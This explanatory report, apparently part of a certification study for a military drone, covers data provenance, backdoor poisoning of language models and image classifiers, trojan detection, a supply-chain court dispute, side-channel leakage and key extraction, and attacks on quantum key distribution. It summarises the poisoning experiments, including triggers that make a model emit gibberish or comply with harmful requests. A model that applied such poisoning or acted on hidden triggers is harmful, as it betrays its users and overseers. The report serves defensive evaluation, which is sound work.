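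When the drone starts up, the security chip calculates the hash of the model file and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature. If the check succeeds, the holder of the matching private key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since. The chip should also reject version numbers older than the current one, because an old model with a known fault still has a valid signature. Drones that stay in service for decades may need post-quantum signatures.

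The training record is harder to verify than the others. An outsider can recalculate the hash of a dataset in minutes, but training the model again may not reproduce the same weights, even with the same data and settings. Parallel processors may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and the rounding differences accumulate. Unless the supplier has made training repeatable, a buyer has to trust that the server recorded what it did.

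Even perfect records prove only origin and integrity, not that a system will work correctly. If an enemy adds altered images to a dataset before the data manager calculates its hash, every later hash will match and every signature will be valid.

### How few altered examples are enough

A *backdoor*, or *trojan*, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Suppose an enemy has added pictures to the drone's training data that show armoured vehicles with a small symbol painted on the roof, all labelled as buses. The model may learn to classify any vehicle with that symbol as a bus. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, because the test pictures do not contain the symbol.

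A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a language model's training data to poison it. Researchers had often assumed this, and if it were true, large models would be difficult to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave larger models more text, as is normal, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in it. Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The team wanted to know whether the trained models would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

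The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger indicated visibly damaged text, and the successful attacks produced increases of more than 200.

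Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished model so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text only slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The lesson about percentages probably applies to the drone, but the figure of 250 does not, because the experiments used text, simple triggers and models much larger than a typical image classifier. A supplier may truthfully say that 99.99% of its pictures come from trusted sources, but in a collection of ten million that leaves 1,000 from elsewhere. It is more useful for a certifier to ask how many pictures any single outsider could have contributed, and whether a second person checked the labels.

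Random sampling is as weak against poisoned training data as it is against a single altered chip. If the largest models' training text consisted of documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), there would be some 260 million documents, and about one in a million would be poisoned. An inspector would have to read about three million for a 95% chance of coming across a poisoned one, and might not recognise it. The gibberish in this study was obvious, but researchers have also poisoned image classifiers with pictures that look normal and have correct labels.

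### Looking for triggers in a finished model

Buyers often receive only a model's finished weights, without the training data. The TrojAI programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, focused on this situation. From 2020, test teams from NIST and other institutions trained large sets of models, some clean and some with trojans, and research groups built programs to tell them apart. The test teams ran these programs on models the groups had never seen. The tests moved from image classifiers to object detectors, malware detectors and, by 2024, large language models.

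*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting trojans. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar clean and trojaned models to compare, which is encouraging for the drone. *Trigger inversion* searches for input patterns that reliably push the model towards one answer, and treats a suspiciously effective pattern as a likely trigger. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably more successful in the programme's tests, especially on larger models.

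In the language-model round of April 2024, the leading programs from four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. However, the round included only trojans whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same programs on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the same kind of change lowered the median score by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but less reliable triggers still matter because an enemy with many vehicles might accept one that works half the time.

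The detectors also tended to work best on models like those they were developed on. Many still worked on a different network architecture but were very sensitive to other changes, such as how fast or how long the developer had trained the model. A detector's score from a TrojAI round is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a supplier's model. A certifier would do better to ask for reference models trained in the same way as the drone's, some with deliberate trojans, and measure how many of the trojans the detector finds.

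False alarms can come from "natural trojans", which Reese and colleagues found can develop in clean models that learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. The drone's model might similarly rely on a pattern common on military vehicles. An examiner may be unable to tell whether somebody planted such a weakness, but this matters more to an investigator than to a commander, since an enemy who discovers the pattern can exploit it either way.

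People cannot always recognise a reconstructed trigger. In a 2024 competition, organisers showed reconstructions to 100 people and asked them to identify each trigger from eight options. With the method entered by one of the TrojAI test teams, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing.

Removing a trojan is harder still. The research groups could weaken triggers without ruining the model's normal performance, but they could not guarantee that nothing remained. If a certifier finds a planted trigger in the drone's model, requiring a new model trained on checked data would be safer than accepting a repaired one. If the certifier finds nothing, they still need records of where the data came from, because the detector may have missed a trojan it was unsuited to find.

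### When a government excludes a supplier

US law also allows the government to exclude a supplier by declaring it a *supply-chain risk*. In 2026 the Department of War used this power against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which held a $200 million contract with the department. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful use". On 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

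The government relied on two laws that define the risk differently. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the risk must come from an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic argued that FASCSA also required a bad motive, that the department had less drastic options, and that the decision violated its rights to free speech and due process. The department argued that the company could build limits into Claude that would stop it from doing authorised national security work. It dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk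 Designation Upheld* (2026).

The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the first law, because enforcing contractual limits in good faith was not sabotage or subversion by an adversary. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under FASCSA by two votes to one. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It therefore counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The majority also accepted the department's preference for a clean break over reviewing each system,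 and found that the contract dispute, not the company's public statements, had led to the ban.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", like the words around it, should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She argued that the majority's reading would let the government punish any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. Seventeen former national security officials later filed a brief supporting a rehearing. They objected that the department had announced its decision four days before the formal determination and justified it afterwards, as described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request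 on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

Under the majority's reading, "supply-chain risk" covers much more than counterfeit chips or poisoned data. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and better provenance records would not have settled the dispute. The National Law Review suggests that the same reading could apply to any supplier that can push software updates or cut off a customer for not paying. A designation is therefore weak evidence of whether a component is genuine or contains a hidden trigger, and a component with excellent evidence on both points can still suddenly become unusable.

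The FASCSA designation also gives contractors a practical reason to keep good records. While it stands, firms may have to certify that they do not use Claude in performing their defence contracts, and it is unclear whether this covers an accounting program or a third-party tool that contains Claude. A drone maker with a complete bill of materials can check what is in the drone, but it would need a separate inventory to check its office and development software.

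## Measuring leakage from chips that run cryptography and AI models

A chip from the right factory, with complete provenance records and unaltered software, can still reveal a cryptographic key to someone who measures its power consumption while it runs. Evaluators therefore measure leakage on the product itself. They have decades of experience with chips that run cryptography and much less with chips that run AI models.

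### Why power use and timing depend on the data

A digital chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage and draws a small burst of current when a bit changes. If an eight-bit register goes from 00001111 to 00001100, two bits flip. If it goes to 11110000 instead, all eight flip and the burst is larger. The changing current also creates a changing magnetic field, which a small coil above the chip can pick up. Evaluators predict these signals by counting either the bits that flip (the *Hamming distance*) or the 1s in a value (the *Hamming weight*).

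Timing can reveal the same secrets. A program may skip a step when a key bit is 0, read some values from fast memory and others from slow memory, or use an instruction that takes longer for some numbers. An attacker can sometimes measure the resulting differences in running time over a network.

### The standard leakage test

The best-established test is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which researchers from the firm Cryptography Research presented in 2011. It compares *traces*, which are recordings of the chip's power use or electromagnetic field during an operation. Whitnall and Oswald set out the procedure in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*. In its main part, the laboratory takes these steps:

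1. It records traces while the chip encrypts one fixed input again and again with a fixed key.
2. It records more traces with the same key but random inputs.
3. At each time point, it calculates Welch's t, which compares the averages of the two groups in relation to the noise.
4. It flags every point where t is above 4.5 or below −4.5.
5. It repeats the comparison with a second set of traces. The chip fails if both comparisons flag the same point in the same direction.

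The formula is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the average of a group at that time point, s its standard deviation and n the number of traces. Suppose the fixed group averages 50.3 millivolts, the random group averages 50.0, and both have a standard deviation of 5. With 1,000 traces in each group, t is 0.3/0.224, or about 1.3, and the laboratory sees nothing unusual. With 20,000 in each, t is 0.3/0.05 = 6, and it flags the point.

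If the chip does not leak, a single point exceeds the threshold less than once in 100,000 comparisons. A long trace may have 100,000 points, so a false alarm is quite likely. The second set of traces is used to catch it. The 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825, the international standard for such tests, specified a 5% risk of false alarms instead. If a laboratory applied that risk to each point separately, a chip with no leak would fail at about 125 of 100,000 points, even with the repetition.

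### False passes, and the step from a leak to a key

In the example, the chip leaks equally in both cases, but the laboratory detects the leak only with the larger number of traces. Whitnall and Oswald give the formula N = 4(z₁ + z₂)²/d² for the total number of traces needed, where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, z₁ is the threshold, and z₂ depends on how reliably the test should find the leak (0.84 for an 80% chance). The example has d = 0.06 and needs about 32,000 traces, while a leak with d = 0.01 needs more than a million. As Whitnall and Oswald read the 2016 edition, a laboratory records 10,000 traces of each kind at security level 3 and 100,000 at level 4, so it would probably miss the smaller leak at either level. They argue that such small leaks matter in this field because traces are easy to collect and the stakes are high.

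Poor alignment also hides leaks. If a chip inserts random delays, the same operation happens at a different time in each trace. If the delays spread the operation evenly over ten time points, the difference at each point falls to a tenth, and the laboratory needs 100 times as many traces to detect it. Under the 2016 edition, laboratories did not try to realign traces at level 3. An attacker who realigned them might find a leak that the laboratory had missed.

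A passing result means little unless the laboratory states the smallest leak the test could have detected. A certifier should ask for this figure and ask that it be based on earlier measurements of similar chips. Whitnall and Oswald warn that estimating it from the test's own data is circular.

Finding a leak is also different from recovering a key. An attacker typically targets a small part of the key, such as one byte, predicts the power use for each of its 256 possible values, and picks the value whose predictions best match the traces. For a 128-bit key, this takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. The t-test doesn't try to recover the key, so a chip may fail because of a signal that nobody can turn into a key. Because the test compares averages at one time point at a time, it may also pass a chip that an attacker could break by combining measurements from two time points.

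### What the three schemes demand

| Scheme | Laboratory's work on side channels | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17825:2024 | Standard closed-box tests for security levels 3 and 4 | Low to medium confidence against conventional attacks |
| FIPS 140-3 | Mostly none: functional and documentary checks, with leakage metrics still in draft | Correct algorithms and, at Level 3, protection against physical tampering |
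| Common Criteria with AVA_VAN.5 | Attempts at the most effective known attacks | The evaluators found no attack within reach of a high attack potential |

ISO (2024) calls its approach "push-button", meaning that the tests are repeatable and moderate in cost. The laboratory works from outside the chip and does not adapt the tests to the chip's countermeasures. According to the standard's introduction, this approach cannot give high assurance, and an attacker with more resources may succeed against a chip that has passed. The tests do not cover emissions from keys moving between parts of the chip.

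FIPS 140-3, the North American scheme for cryptographic modules, has no leakage test in routine use. Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University who has designed post-quantum hardware, describes its testing in *On Certifying PQC Implementations at "High" Assurance Level* (2025) as functional tests plus "checklist compliance". The scheme's design suggests more testing than this, and in an earlier paper Saarinen expected laboratories to use ISO/IEC 17825 at levels 3 and 4. NIST published draft metrics in *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021) and was still working on them in January 2025. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, updated that November, still listed the revision as a draft.

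atsec's *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* announced new editions of the international standards behind the scheme, and ISO's *Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) has separate requirements on such leakage for levels 3 and 4. In November 2025, however, FIPS 140-3 was still based on the 2012 and 2017 editions. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records additions for post-quantum algorithms, including self-tests, which check that a module computes the right answers.

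A buyer can at least see from the certificate whether the scheme covered leakage. For example, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), an online register, lists "Non-invasive security: N/A" for a cryptographic library for the Go programming language. That is reasonable for Level 1 software, which has no chip of its own to measure. On the certificate of a hardware module meant for field use, the same entry is a reason to ask for a separate leakage report.

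Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, evaluators attack the chip. Saarinen lists the methods they must know, which include power and electromagnetic analysis, machine learning on traces and deliberately induced faults. Like the QKD profile, a widely used protection profile for security chips combines EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, but smart-card evaluators score attack potential with their own table. An industry profile at the lower grade AVA_VAN.3 allots 35 person-days to this work. The European scheme EUCC counts AVA_VAN.3 as "high" assurance, so a buyer who needs AVA_VAN.5 must specify it.

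Attempting attacks gives much stronger evidence than a t-test alone, but outsiders cannot easily check it. An industry group agrees on the attacks that evaluators must consider, and Whitnall and Oswald object that it keeps the list private. They also doubt that laboratories can keep trying every effective attack as the number of attacks grows. The two methods work best together because evaluators can use a leakage test to decide where to look, then attempt an attack to find out whether the leak matters.

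### Post-quantum chips

The KyberSlash flaw shows how a sound algorithm can leak secrets through its code. ML-KEM, then called Kyber, had been publicly scrutinised for years when researchers noticed in late 2023 that its official reference code divided numbers that depend on the secret key by the constant 3,329. On some processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others. Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues used these differences to recover keys from two common processors, in minutes with one variant of the flaw and in a few hours with another. Programmers fixed the flaw by replacing the division with a multiplication and a shift, which take the same time for every input.

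The faulty code computed every answer correctly, so a functional test could not have revealed the flaw. The danger also depended on the *compiler*, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor, because some compilers removed the division. Someone who reviewed only the source code might therefore have misjudged a particular product, which is one reason evaluators test an exact version and configuration.

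Hardware can have similar problems. Adams Bridge is an open-source circuit that produces ML-DSA signatures, the main post-quantum kind, for a security unit developed mainly by Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia. Saarinen reports that researchers at FAU recovered the secret key from an October 2024 version with 10,000 traces. He then simulated a later version with more countermeasures and still found leakage, mainly where the circuit moves and transforms the unprotected key at the start of signing. He did not conclude that an attacker could recover the key from the later version. The circuit moves large blocks of data at once, so a trace reveals only how many bits are set in each block, which might help the circuit pass an AVA_VAN evaluation.

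The designers had left key generation unprotected because they reasoned that an attacker needs many traces of the same secret and a chip generates a key only once. But Adams Bridge can also store a key as a short seed and expand it again before each use. An attacker could then record the same expansion many times, so an evaluator needs to know how the customer will store keys as well as how the circuit works.

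When a laboratory applies the t-test to these algorithms, it should vary only the secret parts of the key. Saarinen counts only two of the six components of an ML-DSA secret key as actually secret. If the laboratory compares a fixed key with completely random ones, harmless differences in the other four can make a good chip fail.

Few certified products still support the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM or ML-DSA. In December 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either algorithm. Seventeen were for software and six for hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store and use keys. The popular software library OpenSSL released both algorithms in April 2025, but its validated version did not receive a certificate until November 2026.

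The Luna T7, a hardware security module from Thales, holds a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate and is the first such module with all the post-quantum algorithms in the NSA's recommended suite, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation*. Crypto4A claims to be first with all the algorithms that NIST has approved, which is a different list. Neither claim is about leakage. A buyer would learn more about leakage from the vulnerability analysis behind a Common Criteria certificate, such as the one for Infineon's ML-KEM controller.

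European authorities recommend combining a post-quantum algorithm with an older one, so that an attacker has to break both. Saarinen says the French agency ANSSI suggested to him that, at first, it may be enough for one of the two to resist side-channel attacks. He is unsure, with good reason. If the post-quantum algorithm leaks, only the older one protects the key, and a future quantum computer could break that.

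### Recovering models from AI accelerators

An accelerator multiplies inputs by secret weights in a regular order, so the same methods can target the weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from two Nvidia computers small enough for a drone to carry. Earlier side-channel attacks on graphics processors had recovered only the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers).

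The attack exploits how a chip adds up products. The chip cannot compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … in one step, so it stores partial sums, each of which depends on the previous sum and one or a few new weights. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous sum can test guesses for the next weight against the electromagnetic traces. The attacker must also have the opened device, know the architecture, and practise on an identical device first. The table gives the times for a model that processes one input at a time.

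| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Control of the inputs | Not needed | Needed to limit the work |
| Recording traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Recovering each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that about 15 million traces were recorded on the Jetson Nano. The larger sample size in the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825 is 100,000 traces, 150 times fewer, so a laboratory that stopped there might have found nothing. The newer Orin Nano was quicker to attack, so newer hardware is not necessarily safer.

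At five minutes each, three million weights would take about 28 years on one computer. The work divides easily, so 1,000 computers could finish in about ten days if each kept up that rate. Horvath and colleagues consider models of moderate size well within reach of a well-resourced attacker. Mistakes could accumulate, because an attacker needs each layer's outputs to analyse the next. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, but an army cannot prevent access to a drone it has lost.

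Attackers who do not know the architecture can often recover it first. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combines timing with electromagnetic measurements to distinguish architectures. In the TPUXtract study (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues used electromagnetic traces from Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator, to recover the type, size and other settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy. TPUXtract does not recover weights, but it can supply the architecture that an attack like BarraCUDA requires.

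Data centres try to protect models with *trusted execution environments*, in which the processor encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on these environments. They attached a probe costing less than $1,000 to the memory connection and extracted the keys that Intel processors use to prove that this protection is active. On AMD processors, they extracted a program's signing keys from protected memory. An attacker with the Intel keys can make an unprotected machine look protected, including one that runs AI models on Nvidia's processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, and the manufacturers do not claim to protect against such attacks. Excluding them may be acceptable for a server in a guarded building, but it is unwise for one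 in a vehicle near the front.

### Masking, noise and shielding

*Masking* splits each secret into random shares. ML-KEM, for example, calculates with remainders after division by 3,329. To mask the value 1,000, a chip might pick 2,500 at random and store it with 1,829. The two add up to 4,329, which leaves a remainder of 1,000, but neither share reveals anything on its own. The chip can add masked numbers share by share. Other operations need special circuits, as does switching between the kinds of arithmetic in the algorithm, which need different masks. Saarinen says that designers may have to develop a dozen such circuits for one post-quantum algorithm. He advises against adding them to a finished design, because masking affects the whole architecture.

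A chip can add noise to each trace by running unrelated circuits at the same time or shuffling the order of its operations, which makes the trace less informative. If the noise doubles, an attacker needs about four times as many traces against an unmasked chip and about sixteen times as many against one with two shares, because the attacker must then combine two noisy measurements. Masking and noise are therefore much more effective together. Metal shielding weakens emissions at a distance but helps little once an attacker has opened the case.

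AI accelerators can also be protected. Maji, Banerjee and colleagues built a masked accelerator that showed no exploitable leakage in tests with more than two million traces, but it needed 64% more chip area and 5.5 times as much energy as an unprotected design. On a small drone, the extra energy use would shorten flight time. The tests also used fewer traces than the 15 million recorded on the Jetson Nano, although the chips are too different for a direct comparison. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) aims to retrofit protection to the existing Edge TPU, which would suit armies that buy commercial parts.

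### Military rules on emissions

Armed forces worried about emissions long before anyone attacked smart cards. According to *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, a declassified NSA history, engineers at Bell Laboratories noticed during the Second World War that an American encryption machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory. To convince the army, they recorded a working machine's signals from a building about 25 metres away and recovered about 75% of the secret text. In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published a way to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its emissions, using equipment anyone could buy.

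The military rules that followed are known as TEMPEST. NATO's standard, SDIP-27, has three levels. Level A assumes an eavesdropper may be in the next room, Level B about 20 metres away, and Level C about 100 metres. Authorities can also measure how strongly a building weakens signals and allow less protected equipment deep inside it. The levels are public, but the emission limits and test methods are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence behind a TEMPEST certificate is.

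TEMPEST matters more for the drone's ground station than for the drone, because the station displays the video and the labels, perhaps in a building that outsiders can approach. The emission limits are set for an eavesdropper at a distance, so a TEMPEST certificate does not show that a chip will resist a probe placed directly on it. The same applies to the two headquarters, where the basic QKD profile relies on the site's own security to protect emissions inside it.

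### If the drone is captured

An opponent who recovers the drone after a crash can copy the model file without using a side channel if the file is stored unencrypted in an ordinary memory chip. The signature check at start-up does not prevent copying, because a signature only reveals changes. The check is also not a target for leakage attacks, because the security chip performs it with a public key. The army should first require the supplier to encrypt the model file and close the maintenance ports.

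The decryption key then becomes the most attractive target because it may have only 256 bits, while three million 8-bit weights have 24 million. Common encryption methods process a file in 16-byte blocks, so decrypting this model once would use the key 187,500 times and could give the opponent nearly as many traces. The supplier should mask the decryption circuit and change keys within the file. Evaluators know how to test this, and an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation would cover it if the security target included model decryption.

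The keys for the radio link need the same protection. The army can limit the damage from losing a drone by giving each drone its own radio keys and cancelling the lost drone's keys. It cannot do this with the weights because they are the same in every drone, and replacing them means training and evaluating a new model.

The accelerator has to work with decrypted weights, so it may leak them even if the decryption circuit is perfect. None of the three schemes automatically requires a laboratory to test the accelerator. ISO/IEC 17825 and FIPS 140-3 cover cryptographic modules, and a Common Criteria evaluation would include the accelerator only if the security target listed the weights as an asset and placed the accelerator inside the boundary. The army would therefore have to require the test in the contract. The laboratory could use the t-test with fixed and random weights, as Horvath and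 colleagues did to locate the leakage, and then try to recover a sample of the weights. It should assume that the opponent has months to attack the chip, because nobody will be guarding the wreck.

The result also affects the claim about disguised vehicles, which assumed an opponent with no access to the weights or the drone. Once the army loses a drone, it cannot rely on that assumption unless it has good evidence that the weights cannot be extracted from a captured drone. Without such evidence, it should have the model tested against an opponent who has the weights.

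## Testing quantum key distribution equipment against attack

An opponent usually has to capture a chip or get close to it to measure its leakage. A QKD module is more exposed, because an optical fibre runs from unguarded ground into its optics. An evaluator must therefore assume that an attacker can send any light into the module and measure any light that comes out.

The security proof covers only part of this. Alfassi, Gelles and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity of Quantum Key Distribution Implementations*, explain that most QKD schemes use qubits, quantum systems with two basic states, such as horizontal and vertical polarisation. Real photons can also vary in number, arrival time and wavelength, and the equipment may react to these differences in ways the proof leaves out. The team also borrows the term *attack surface* from computer security for all the points where an attacker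 can put something into a system or get something out. For the two headquarters, these points include both ends of the fibre, the ordinary channel and any radio waves that escape from the rooms.

### Bright light that takes control of the detectors

Many QKD receivers detect photons with avalanche photodiodes. The circuit holds the diode at such a high voltage that a single photon can set off an avalanche of current, which the electronics register as a click. Steady bright light drives the diode out of this sensitive state. The detector is then blind to single photons and clicks only when a pulse exceeds a certain energy, like an ordinary light sensor. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

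1. The attacker cuts the fibre and measures each pulse from the sender, choosing a setting at random.
2. The attacker blinds the receiver's two detectors and sends a bright pulse that encodes the result just measured.
3. If the receiver has chosen the same setting as the attacker, all the light reaches one detector, which clicks.
4. If the receiver has chosen the other setting, the light splits evenly between the detectors, and neither half is strong enough to cause a click.

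The receiver records only bits that the attacker already knows. When the modules compare settings, they discard the cases where the attacker's setting differed from the sender's, so the error rate does not rise.

The attack needs a pulse that always causes a click at full strength and never at half strength. Makarov, Abrikosov and colleagues found such pulses for a detector from the Russian manufacturer QRate (*Preparing a commercial quantum key distribution system for certification against implementation loopholes*, 2023). With the detector blinded by 250 microwatts of light, pulses of up to 12 femtojoules never caused a click, and pulses above about 22 femtojoules always did. A pulse of 23 femtojoules meets both conditions, because half of it is 11.5 femtojoules.

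To test a receiver, a laboratory shines light of increasing power into it, adds trigger pulses and checks whether it can control the clicks without setting off an alarm. QRate's alarm measures the current through the diode. In a preliminary test, its readout was 400 to 1,200 units in normal operation and 2,100 to 2,400 during blinding. But later tests showed that the alarm reliably caught only continuous light, not pulsed light, because it averaged the current over too long a time. An evaluator who tried only continuous light would therefore have passed it. QRate then built a faster circuit, which the researchers were still testing when they published.

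### Light sent in to read the settings

The attack on the link described earlier, in which reflected laser light reveals the sender's settings, is called a *Trojan-horse attack*. The light picks up this information in the modulator, which sets the state of each pulse. Manufacturers weaken the light with isolators and with attenuators, which absorb it in both directions.

Suppose an attacker of the link between the two headquarters can send in 10¹¹ photons per pulse, and the total loss on the way in and out is 170 decibels. Every 10 decibels divides the light by ten, so the number of photons that come out per pulse is

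μ = 10¹¹ × 10^(−170/10) = 10⁻⁶

or one photon for every million pulses. The input has a limit because too much power destroys the fibre or the components. Tan, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *Wide-spectrum security of quantum key distribution*, assume a maximum of 1.9 × 10²⁰ photons per second, which is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ per pulse on a link that sends 1.25 billion pulses per second. On a slower link, the same laser supplies more photons per pulse.

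The modules can compensate for a known leak by shortening the key. In the earlier formula for the usable fraction of the bits, 1 − 2h(Q), one h(Q) pays for error correction and the other for what the attacker may have learned. Lucamarini, Choi and colleagues (2015), in *Practical security bounds against the Trojan-horse attack in quantum key distribution*, increase the attacker's share by replacing the measured error rate e with a larger value, e′:

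fraction = 1 − h(e′) − f·h(e)

e′ = e + 4Δ′(1 − Δ′)(1 − 2e) + 4(1 − 2Δ′)·√(Δ′(1 − Δ′)·e(1 − e))

Δ′ = [1 − exp(−μ)·cos μ] / 2Y

Here f allows for imperfect error correction, and Y is the probability that a photon from the sender causes a click at the receiver. Dividing by Y makes a leak more harmful on a long link. An attacker could block the pulses for which they learned nothing from the returning light and pass on the rest, and the missing pulses would look like ordinary loss in the fibre.

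A typical fibre loses 8 decibels over the 40-kilometre link. With detectors that register 12.5% of photons, Y is about 0.02. The table uses assumed values of 1% for the error rate and 1.2 for f.

| Round-trip loss | Photons out per pulse | e′ | Usable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0 | 1.0% | 82% |
| 170 dB | 10⁻⁶ | 1.2% | 81% |
| 150 dB | 10⁻⁴ | 4.0% | 66% |
| 140 dB | 10⁻³ | 17% | 26% |
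| 130 dB | 10⁻² | Over 50% | None |

These figures are for a perfect single-photon source and very long keys. In most real systems, the sender uses laser pulses and randomly varies their brightness (the *decoy-state* method) to expose an attacker who exploits pulses that contain several photons. Lucamarini and colleagues found that a leak of 10⁻⁶ hardly reduces the key rate of such a system over distances up to 100 kilometres, provided the attacker cannot also read the brightness settings.

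Makarov and colleagues reached a less reassuring result for QRate's system. They assumed a 100-watt laser, which at QRate's lower pulse rate supplies 2.5 × 10¹² photons per pulse. The components' data sheets gave a round-trip loss of 172 decibels, so about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ photons per pulse would leak out. A later proof, which allows for the limited length of real keys, gives no key at most distances for a similar system with a leak this large. They estimated that QRate needed at least 40 decibels more isolation to reduce the leak to about 10⁻⁹. A leak of 10⁻⁶ may therefore be harmless under one proof and a thousand times too large under another, so a certifier should ask which proof the manufacturer's isolation target comes from.

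### Why one wavelength is not enough

Data sheets normally give an isolator's loss only near its design wavelength, so they do not show how much lower the loss is at other wavelengths an attacker might use. Makarov and colleagues show measurements of one isolator with a loss of about 60 decibels at 1,550 nanometres but only 11 at 1,150. If the link between the headquarters depended on such an isolator, the round-trip loss could fall from 170 to 121 decibels. About 0.08 photons per pulse would then come out, and the modules could not produce a safe key.

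Tan and colleagues built a test bench to look for these gaps. A white-light laser shines through one component at a time, and a spectrum analyser compares the light with and without the component. The bench covers 400 to 2,300 nanometres and can measure losses of up to 70 decibels. Where a component blocks more light than the instrument can measure, the team counts only the loss it can demonstrate. The team then adds up the losses of all components along the attacker's path and looks for the wavelength with the lowest total.

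The team compared three designs for a sending module. A design with only attenuators, isolators and a coil of fibre was vulnerable near 1,200 and 1,900 nanometres. At those wavelengths, an attack cut the distance over which the module could guarantee a key to well below 60% of the distance without an attack. Adding a common telecommunications filter did not fix this, because the filter passes much of the light outside its working range. With a different filter, based on a fine grating inside the fibre, the module kept over 93% of the distance at every wavelength measured.

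To block light outside the measured range, the equipment needs barriers whose effect follows from known physics. A tightly coiled fibre loses long wavelengths through its sides, and a thin silicon window absorbs short ones. Tan and colleagues have not finished designing these barriers, and in their quick test a coil let through more long-wavelength light than they expected. They suspect a measurement error, but a certifier would need to see the test repeated.

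### Light from the detectors and light into the source

Avalanche photodiodes can also emit a faint flash of light when they click, called *backflash*, and some of this light can travel back into the fibre. If the flash's polarisation depends on which detector produced it, an attacker can read the bit without sending anything in. Makarov and colleagues cite a flash probability of up to 10% per click. At that rate, if the receiver's filters and isolators weakened the light by 30 decibels, the attacker would learn about one bit in 10,000. The laboratory needs a single-photon detector for this test, because the flash is too faint for an ordinary spectrum analyser and covers a wide range of wavelengths.

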